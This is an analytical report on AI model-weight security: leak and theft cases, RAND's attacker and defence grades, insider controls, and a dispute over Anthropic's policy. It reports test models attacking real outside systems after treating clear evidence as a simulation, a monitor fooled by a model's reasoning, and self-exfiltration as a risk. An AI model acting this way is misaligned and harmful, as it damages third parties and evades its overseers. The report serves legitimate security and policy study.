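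- An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The victims lost data and control of their systems, and Anthropic lost control of what its models were doing, but the weights did not leak.

Anthropic began looking for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found the first three incidents. The US congressman Greg Casar asked in a follow-up letter, published by his office, whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no others. There was a fourth, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Staff came across them in August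 while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator that had agreed to investigate. By then the Opus 4.6 break-in was about seven months old.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported on 10 September that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity testing. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A fifth such incident in Anthropic's records is therefore fairly unlikely, although the company relied on one of its models to recognize misbehaviour by others.

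Some of the runs took more than 30 hours of active work, and Anthropic learned of all of them afterwards. The research model stopped by itself once it identified its target as a real system. This may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's monitors sampled only 0.2% of the kind of traffic in which the incidents took place.

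Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models when it learned of the problem, and resumed them after setting new rules for evaluators. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a new classifier that checks for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed between July and September. At first it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it could see was a simulation. After a closer look, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were too willing to do harm to finish a task. Mythos 5 was the worst case. When Anthropic reran its transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model wrote more often that it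 might cause harm but mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these numbers to real situations, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. One of Anthropic's monitors also failed when tested on the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake.

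A sealed test environment would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic argues. But in late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar experience with no configuration mistake, after deliberately connecting the models to the internet. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, the models took unauthorized actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious, a model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for the change. So a lab that shares a withheld model with a trustworthy evaluator still has to worry about what the model does during testing.

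### Lost use, lost weights and lost business data

| Case | What the developer lost | How it came to light | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Control of use | A tip from outside | Anthropic cut off access |
| Missing biological filters, 2025–26 | Control of use | Unclear | Anthropic closed the gap |
| Cybersecurity tests, disclosed July–September 2026 | Control of use | Anthropic's search, after OpenAI's disclosure | The runs ended; Anthropic then paused such tests |
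| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | A public link | Nothing |
| Miqu, 2024 | Weights | A public upload | Nothing |
| Mercor breach, by April 2026 | Business data | Unclear | Unclear |

In the three cases of lost use, the developer could fix the problem once it knew about it. Meta and Mistral could not do so once their weights were public. Hackers took details of Anthropic's practices from Mercor. Those details were not enough to run a model, but they helped the Discord group find one.

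The leaked copies of LLaMA and Miqu were ones that the developers had handed over themselves. There seems to have been no publicly confirmed case, by December 2025 or in the year since, of an outsider stealing a leading closed model's weights by breaking into a lab or its host.

That record is only moderately reassuring. Both leaks became known because the leakers published the files. A government or criminal group that wanted a model for itself would not do that. Copying weights also leaves the originals in place, so no missing file would reveal the theft. Anthropic needed an outside tip to notice two weeks of unauthorized use of Mythos Preview, and another company's disclosure to notice that its models had attacked real systems. A quiet theft of weights could go unnoticed for at least as long as those incidents did.

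## Who would try to steal the weights, and what are they capable of?

The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu either had the files already or got them from someone who did. Any other thief would have to get past the defences of a lab or a host. An amateur would almost certainly fail, but no company can yet count on stopping a government that makes the theft a top priority.

### Five grades of attacker

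Much of this subject's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organization. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five grades of "operational capacity" (OC).

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
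| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

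Each grade describes a single operation, so the same government can run operations at several grades. According to RAND, the most capable states can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. Insiders have far less money and skill than a criminal gang, but they start with access. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment.

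### How likely each is to get in

RAND listed 38 ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords and keys
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- difficult forms of access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
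- unauthorized physical access
- supply chain attacks, which go through the target's suppliers
- human intelligence, or spying through people

The researchers asked the experts how likely a single operation of each grade was to succeed with each vector. The table gives a sample of the answers.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
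| Drawing on a large stock of unknown software flaws | Under 20% | Under 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Tampering with a supplier's services or equipment | Under 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing staff | Under 20% | Under 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | Under 20% | Under 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

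The experts scored attacks on a hypothetical average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, and a real theft would usually need several such steps. The scores are therefore not the odds of stealing Claude. The experts agreed much less about state operations than about amateurs and criminals. RAND thought the scores might be too low, because most of the attacks by well-funded states that its interviewees knew of had never become public.

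### Five levels of defence

Each security level (SL) should withstand the attacker grade with the same number, and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Ordinary commercial security, such as two-step logins and prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Best practice throughout the company, weights on servers only and never on laptops, outside security reviews |
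| SL3 | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying them hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing (hardware that hides data from the machine's operator), four layers |
| SL5 | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

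RAND meant these levels as a rough guide, not a certification standard. A company can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another, since excellent software security won't stop a bribed technician from removing a disk. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online commentary, puts the leading labs at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to ordinary state operations as well as the most ambitious ones.

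### Why a government would want the weights

A government with Mythos's weights could search for flaws in other countries' software without Anthropic seeing what it was examining. It would also save the cost of training a model. In 2024 RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

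Governments may want future models even more, because a model that can do AI research could help its owner build better ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a lab that is close to automating its research as the main case for the highest level of protection. Such a lab would get more and more of a model's value from using it internally. On that reasoning, a spy might prefer Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 to Mythos. A government might also want to sabotage a rival's model, for instance by corrupting its training data, so the draft standard covers tampering as well as theft.

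Distillation is cheaper and less risky than breaking into a data centre. In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused Chinese companies of distillation campaigns and wrote that these took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". But Anthropic's filters block most users from using Mythos's hacking skills, so a government that wants those skills has more reason to steal the weights.

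### What a state can do that criminals cannot

A state can build up a supply of undisclosed software flaws. Chinese law requires people who find a flaw to report it to the government before they tell the software's maker, according to RAND, and the US government has its own process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. An attacker with two undisclosed flaws might get through only one layer of defence, while one with 50 can break layer after layer, including the monitoring software that should raise the alarm. The higher security levels therefore call for many independent layers.

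Both criminals and states attack suppliers, but a state can also secretly own one. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption machines, and weakened the products it sold. A state targeting an AI lab might own a company that makes the lab's network equipment or cooling systems.

Intelligence agencies also have more ways than criminal gangs to get help from insiders. A gang can bribe an employee, but an agency can get its own agent hired and wait years for that agent to be promoted, or put pressure on an employee's relatives who live in the agency's country. An agency can also protect its officers from prosecution.

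A government can also legally order a company on its territory to give it access and forbid the company to tell anyone. In its estimates, RAND mostly assumed a foreign government working in secret, and it warned that weights would be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

This matters for Glasswing because its partners are in more than 15 countries. A government with no leverage over Anthropic may have plenty over a local power company that uses Mythos. It could use that company to send requests to the model or collect a list of unrepaired flaws in the power grid, but the company wouldn't have the weights. To steal those, the government would look for a data centre that stores them, ideally in a country where it could compel the operator or recruit the staff. The regions that store Mythos aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how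 exposed the weights are to this kind of theft. Keeping the weights in fewer countries would reduce the risk even if the number of partners kept growing.

A thief might still use a partner's hijacked account as a first step towards the weights. RAND's list of attacks includes a prompt that makes the machine running the model execute the attacker's code. The experts gave criminals and states a 60–80% chance of success with this attack against an average company. The thief would then have to copy a very large file out of the host's network.

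### Two hundred partners or four copies

A simple calculation shows why the number of partners and the number of copies are separate risks. Suppose each organization has a chance p of a serious break-in each year, and that the break-ins are independent. The chance of at least one among n organizations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each organization independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of 200 API partners is compromised is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. For four holders of the weights (say the lab, two cloud hosts and a government contractor), it is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%.

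The 87% is the chance that the lab loses control of some use of the model, in which case an intruder might obtain working exploits or a partner's confidential code before the lab closed the account. The 4% is the chance of losing the model for good. That chance rises to about 18% over five years, although an old model's weights are worth less each year. Adding another 200 partners would not change the 4%, except through attacks like the malicious prompt, but a fifth copy of the weights would raise it to about 5%.

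The 1% is an illustration, and it is probably too low for the partners, since outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The holders of the weights have much better security than most partners, but they also attract much more capable attackers. If each holder had a 10% chance per year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 34%.

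Break-ins at different partners aren't independent either, because many partners use the same operating systems, browsers and security products, and one unknown flaw could expose dozens of them at once. In the extreme case where all 200 were always broken into together, the yearly chance of any break-in would be only 1%, but it would affect every partner. Hosts that buy equipment from the same suppliers could also be exposed together. A state would also choose its targets, starting with the least secure partner if it wanted to use the model, or the least secure holder of the weights if it wanted to steal them.

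### Has AI made these attacks cheaper?

RAND marked the attacks that its researchers thought could change very quickly, including tricking staff, cracking passwords and every attack specific to AI. It did not mark finding unknown software flaws, where Mythos has since made the most obvious difference. In 2024 the experts gave a criminal gang only a 20–40% chance of success with a large stock of such flaws. Given how many flaws Glasswing's first partners found, a gang with unfiltered access to a similar model might now build a stock that once took an intelligence agency to build.

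Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that AI would make weaker attackers more dangerous. Nevo expected attackers to adopt new tools quickly while testing, approval and coordination slowed defenders down. Anthropic's partners have so far found flaws faster than anyone can repair them, which fits this prediction. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is also making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect, which would weaken any threat of retaliation.

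AI helps attackers much less with a state's other capabilities. A model can write a convincing email to a data-centre technician, but it can't buy a chip supplier or order a cloud company to give attackers access. Criminals have probably come closer to OC4 in attacks on software but remain far behind in the other categories. The OC grades are based on headcount and budget, so they are becoming a poorer guide to what an attacker can do now that software agents can do some of the specialists' work.

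### What it would take to stop a top-priority operation

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. A year later Nevo wrote that the United States was still years away from it. No existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. Nevo proposed that the government first build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, then full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

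In a draft published in March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues try to specify in detail what such a place would need. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. In their design, the lab would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit within that network in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building and running only code that the lab had tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would hamper a thief even if every other defence failed.

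The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where US officials handle secret intelligence, including shielding to block the faint radio signals that computers give off. Staff would go through five levels of vetting, and critical operations on the weights would need two people. The lab would also need chips that keep the weights hidden from the rest of the computer, and today's chips don't do this well enough.

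The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its target has moved little since May 2025, when one of its two leaders said in the talk *Security* (2025) that labs should have the option within three years. A researcher's profile published by MATS, an AI safety training programme, says the team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs. But secure buildings and new chips take years to produce, and the draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state.

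The draft also does not cover partners' use of Mythos, because it deals with training and internal use on an isolated network, and partners reach Mythos over the internet. RAND made a similar exception for models in commercial service and said protecting those at SL5 needed more research. So Anthropic could in principle put Model 2 behind SL5 defences in a few years, but nobody has shown how to do the same for a model that serves the public from several companies' data centres.

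Cost is another obstacle. As Nevo points out, a lab would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. This is a good argument for public funding. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. The leaders rated a national policy for deterring states from theft and sabotage as most important. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, but a deterrence policy would not obviously bring it business.

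### Stealing the know-how instead

A state might get much of what it wants by stealing methods for building and running models instead of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examines this kind of theft. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country two years behind that stole all the missing methods could match a rival's performance with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

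A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but using it takes chips, data and skilled engineers. Stealing methods is therefore a better substitute for stealing weights if the thief is a government with large data centres than if it is a criminal gang. Someone who steals the weights may also learn some of the methods by studying them.

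Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. A file of several terabytes takes time to copy, but an employee can give away some important ideas in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal know-how, including six that their 2024 framework for weights didn't have. The experts they consulted worried most about human sources. They thought even amateurs could use several of the routes, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

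The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that no single employee has all of it. At the highest level, the restrictions include travel limits, a ban on remote work on protected methods and possibly living quarters on site. A lab that competes for researchers is unlikely to accept those conditions voluntarily.

An API partner learns little about how Anthropic trained Mythos. A host probably learns more. AWS, for example, receives a copy of each developer's software for running its models, and that software may contain valuable methods.

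### Is protection from states realistic?

Some experts RAND interviewed said that no system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. Their case is strongest when the weights are in daily use, because the weights then have to be on many machines, which engineers must repair and update, and a thief needs only one way in. States have also broken into organizations with far more experience of secrecy than any AI lab, including US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. Other experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker.

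Most work with a model requires only its answers, so a lab can keep the weights behind an interface that returns nothing else. This removes many opportunities to steal them, though someone still has to maintain the machines behind the interface.

Incomplete protection is also useful. A lab at SL4 should be safe from most of the 100 or more operations that a leading state can run each year, so the state would have to make the theft one of its few top priorities. Even then, a delay would give defenders time to repair their software. Nevo adds that developing the tools for SL5 does not commit anyone to using them, and that starting only once a model clearly needs them would be too late.

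The sceptics seem right about Mythos as Anthropic runs it today, but their argument does not justify leaving it at SL3. If Anthropic decided that a future model had to be safe from every state, it would have to keep the model off the internet, and partners could use it only at a secure site.

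## Which insiders could take the weights, at the lab and at its partners?

The insiders who could copy Mythos's weights are some of Anthropic's staff and some employees of the cloud companies that host the model. An employee of an ordinary partner has only a login, which could be misused or sold. Anthropic controls its own staff directly but relies mostly on the hosts to control theirs. Its critics dispute whether it has kept its promise to protect the weights from the hosts' employees.

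### What each group can reach

| Group | What they could take | Which controls reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff and contractors with access to the systems that hold the weights | The weights, and know-how about training | The lab's approvals, monitoring and vetting |
| Host employees with physical or administrative access to the machines | The weights, if they can get past the host's protections | The host's controls, which the lab can demand but doesn't run |
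| Partner employees with logins or API keys | Answers, including working exploits, and the partner's list of unrepaired flaws | The lab's filters, logs and power to close accounts, plus the partner's own checks |

A person's employer is a poor guide to what they can access. The contractors who got into Mythos Preview in April worked for Anthropic's vendors, but they had only an API key, so they could take no more than a partner's employee could. A data centre technician has no contract with Anthropic but may work next to the machines that run Claude.

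Anthropic published its requirements for hosts in May 2025, when it first applied its stricter security rules. Hosts must have controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including protection against insiders, audit logs, code review by several people and an approval step before anyone gets access to a deployed model. Anthropic hasn't published evidence that each host meets these requirements.

Copies in classified networks add another set of insiders. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov ran in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work inside an accredited network. Clearances make careless or dishonest users less likely, but the cloud's administrators are probably the people best placed to copy the weights there, and Anthropic can't watch them.

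### The May 2025 change

Anthropic's stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is a different standard from RAND's SL3. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a company that meets the security half of ASL-3 is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers covered include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". The policy excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

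Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. It also narrowed the promise by excluding "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", where Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, it includes a junior engineer who can ask for an hour's access but classes a brilliant hacker in the sales team as a basic insider.

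Critics complained that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic said the dangers behind ASL-3 didn't call for protection against these people. It was mainly worried about large numbers of amateurs getting a model's help with biological or chemical weapons, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. The standard also applied to models that could automate a junior researcher's work, but for those Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

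The argument about amateurs overlooks leaks. One insider who posts the files online, as the Miqu leaker did, gives every amateur an unguarded copy. The policy still covered criminal gangs, but a gang that takes over such an employee's account gets the employee's access, so poor protection against insiders also weakens protection against gangs. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand an insider, so a lab could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

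### Habryka's argument about the hosts

Six months later the argument moved to the cloud companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that a model's weights are at most as secure as the company whose computers run them. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams.
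2. Nothing in the policy exempts such teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They aren't Anthropic's insiders, and they don't fit among the ten or so groups with state-level resources.
3. Claude's weights are in many of these companies' ordinary data centres.
4. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice.
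5. A competent team with that much access could read the weights out of a machine's memory.
6. Anthropic is therefore probably breaking its own policy.

For the fifth step, Habryka relied partly on an Anthropic paper about what data centres would need to keep weights hidden from their operators. Most of the measures it listed were not standard practice. Habryka did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and was more concerned with whether the policy meant anything.

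The post appeared on the day Anthropic announced that Claude would be available through Microsoft. Habryka suspected this made the problem worse, because Microsoft's data centres had a poorer reputation for security. That worry applies less to Mythos, since the Mythos models Microsoft sells run on infrastructure that Anthropic operates. The rest of the argument also applies to AWS and Google.

### The replies from Anthropic

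Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including the clouds. He couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing, and agreed that Anthropic would be in compliance if so. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly by email that the May update dealt with the concern, and added some comments off the record.

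Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, gave a different defence, arguing that the scenario was out of scope because the May update excluded sophisticated insiders. He also doubted that the cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI is anywhere near its present abilities. In his view, ASL-3 was meant to stop individual terrorists and small groups, and rival companies hardly added to that risk.

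Habryka answered that "insider" naturally means Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky's reading would allow Anthropic to send unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive without breaking its policy. Habryka estimated that this reading would count 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, when most readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that covers anyone with authorized access, and did not think that thousands of people at the partners were authorized to access the weights.

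Anthropic's definition concerns access to *systems that process* the weights, which a data-centre manager plainly has. Karnofsky admitted to thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves, and to not knowing, even after asking around, why the policy was worded as it was. Habryka pointed out that executives and technicians without such authorization were then no longer exempt, so the original charge stood. Karnofsky finally agreed that people at the hosts with physical access but no authorization were in scope. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, but Karnofsky was not the one deciding this and did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked the hosts.

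They also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. Habryka cited Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests in reply to the objection that no large company would take such a risk.

### Who was right?

Only the second step depends on what "insider" means, and Habryka's reading of the word is better. The policy's footnote defining the two kinds of insider is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic's explanation of the May change refers to "employees". The policy also has a separate clause on third-party environments, which requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard there too. Another participant in the online discussion searched RAND's report on securing weights,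 which Anthropic cites as guidance. The report almost always mentions only employees when it discusses insider threats, although one phrase seems to allow for other people.

The fourth and fifth steps depend on facts about the hosts that aren't public. The host's ordinary systems may stop a manager from getting near the right machine unnoticed. AWS, for instance, designs its servers so that its own administrators can't log in and read a customer's data. It is less clear whether such designs also stop someone who can open the machine, and Anthropic's paper suggests that in 2025 they often did not. Habryka's conclusion is therefore plausible but unproven. Anthropic could have settled much of this by stating which host employees it counts as insiders, without giving attackers anything useful.

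The policy also let Anthropic interpret the rules that applied to it. Where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy decided what it meant, and the company aimed to clarify the wording in the next update. Karnofsky promised to push for that clarification.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy again. It dropped the fixed list of ASL-3 requirements as too rigid but kept the name for the protections it already had. In the accompanying Risk Report, Anthropic repeated the old definition of a sophisticated insider almost word for word and left such people out of scope. It still didn't explain whether a host's staff could be insiders. It gave a new reason for the exclusion, which was that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is more candid than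 its May 2025 argument that the protection was unnecessary.

Anthropic still has to keep its protections at that level or better. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre for AI governance, counts this among the commitments that hold regardless of what competitors do. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* seems too generous in reading the new policy as requiring protection against insiders as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO" across the whole industry for AI that can automate research, but Anthropic declines to commit to them alone. For Mythos, the public promise on insiders is about as strong as it was in May 2025.

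### How the main controls work, and where they stop

The simplest control is to give fewer people standing (always-on) access. The lab can let most researchers send requests to a model without letting them open its files. But someone still has to repair the machines and update the software that loads the weights, and an engineer who can change that software may be able to take the weights without having access to the files. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and has Claude help review the routine ones.

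An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key and write a justification, and a second person has to approve the request at the time. The permission then expires automatically. A stolen password is therefore not enough to get access, and a dishonest employee needs a colleague who will collude or approve the request carelessly.

Requiring approval by two people works best where few have access. Suppose each person with access independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights. Among 100 people, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The chance that at least two are willing is only about 0.5%, and they would still have to find each other. Among 2,500 people, the middle of Habryka's larger estimate, the chances are about 92% and 71%. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and most of those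 2,500 people probably couldn't get past the hosts' protections, but this rough calculation shows why it matters how many of the hosts' staff can reach the machines.

The weak point in practice is the second person, who may stop reading requests after approving dozens of honest ones a week. Labs also tend to need a quicker route for emergencies, which an insider can exploit by waiting for an emergency or causing one. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

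Time limits shorten the period in which a stolen or misused account is dangerous. According to Anthropic, staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. This does little to stop an insider who prepares the copying in advance and starts it as soon as they get permission, unless something else slows the transfer.

Background checks can turn up a criminal record, a false CV or an undeclared tie to a foreign company. They work less well against people who change their minds after joining, or who break the rules without bad intentions, like the enthusiast who leaked Miqu. A lab can check its own staff, but it has to rely on the host to check the host's technicians, and on whatever checks it requires a partner to run on the partner's staff.

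Administrators can often switch off monitoring or edit the logs, so the usual answer is to send the logs to a system that a different team runs. Anthropic collects its security logs centrally, uses software to look for odd patterns, and sets out decoys that no honest employee would have a reason to open. Inside a host's data centre, the equivalent logs belong to the host. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could see tamper-proof records of who had physically approached the machines there, and Anthropic has published nothing that contradicts this.

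### Three cases, none known to involve weights

The most serious case to reach a verdict involved Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to the US Justice Department, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors said Ding pasted the text into a notes program on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The material concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres and did not include a model's weights.

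A check at hiring would have helped little, since the copying began about three years later. Google's monitoring also failed to stop it for almost a year. The same method would not work for a large model, because several terabytes of weights would not fit into a notes program.

In the second case, a civil suit filed in August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI alleged that a former engineer, Xuechen Li, had copied trade secrets about its chatbot Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge's early order temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there but did not decide whether Li had stolen anything. xAI does not appear to have alleged that Li took Grok's weights.

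In the third case, TechSpot (2026), in *OpenAI employee arrested...*, reported that an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October 2026, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. In November the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. A recording device there could pick up plans and technical discussions, but not a file of weights.

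All three cases concern know-how, which suggests that know-how is easier to take than weights or that people who take weights are better at avoiding notice, but three cases are too few to tell which. All three also involve the labs' own staff. No comparable case against a cloud host's employee seems to be public, although a host that caught an employee doing this would have good reasons to keep quiet.

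### The model as an insider

Labs now treat the model itself as a possible insider, because a model that writes code and runs commands inside the company has some of the same access as an engineer. Both the February Risk Report and Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview list "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out, as one way a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI law, also classes self-exfiltration as an insider threat and recommends running models in sealed environments. In February, Anthropic had a second model check at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude made for more than 90% of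 its employees. The checker caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, but it also raised about 10,000 alarms a week, and after automated filtering a researcher read about 20 transcripts. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents, though some employees and some work on sensitive clusters remained outside it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Requiring approval by two people should be a fairly good defence, since a model can't press a physical security key, though it could persuade an employee to press one.

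## What must a partner do to get access and keep it?

Ordinary partners have logins but no copy of the weights, so Anthropic's conditions for them cover who gets a login, how well partners protect it and what they do with the model's answers. The conditions are stricter for riskier work, but Anthropic mostly relies on partners to report their own security truthfully.

The conditions for the original Glasswing partners are the hardest to determine. In June Anthropic wrote that each new organization would have to meet "our security requirements" before getting access, and in August it called them strict. It doesn't appear to have published them. The best public evidence is the Cyber Verification Program, which most newcomers have applied through since October.

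### The three tiers

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
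| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Required controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, seven-day keys, company accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

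For Defense Access, Anthropic mainly checks identity. An individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. On a Team subscription, approval covers every user, so a small company can't get approval for its security staff alone.

Red Team applicants must show that they do this work professionally. A company's in-house team needs proof of a security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test, and supply certifications, public research or a redacted report. A testing firm needs only one piece of evidence, such as a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. That seems a low bar, because finding a flaw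 doesn't show that the firm can protect a login.

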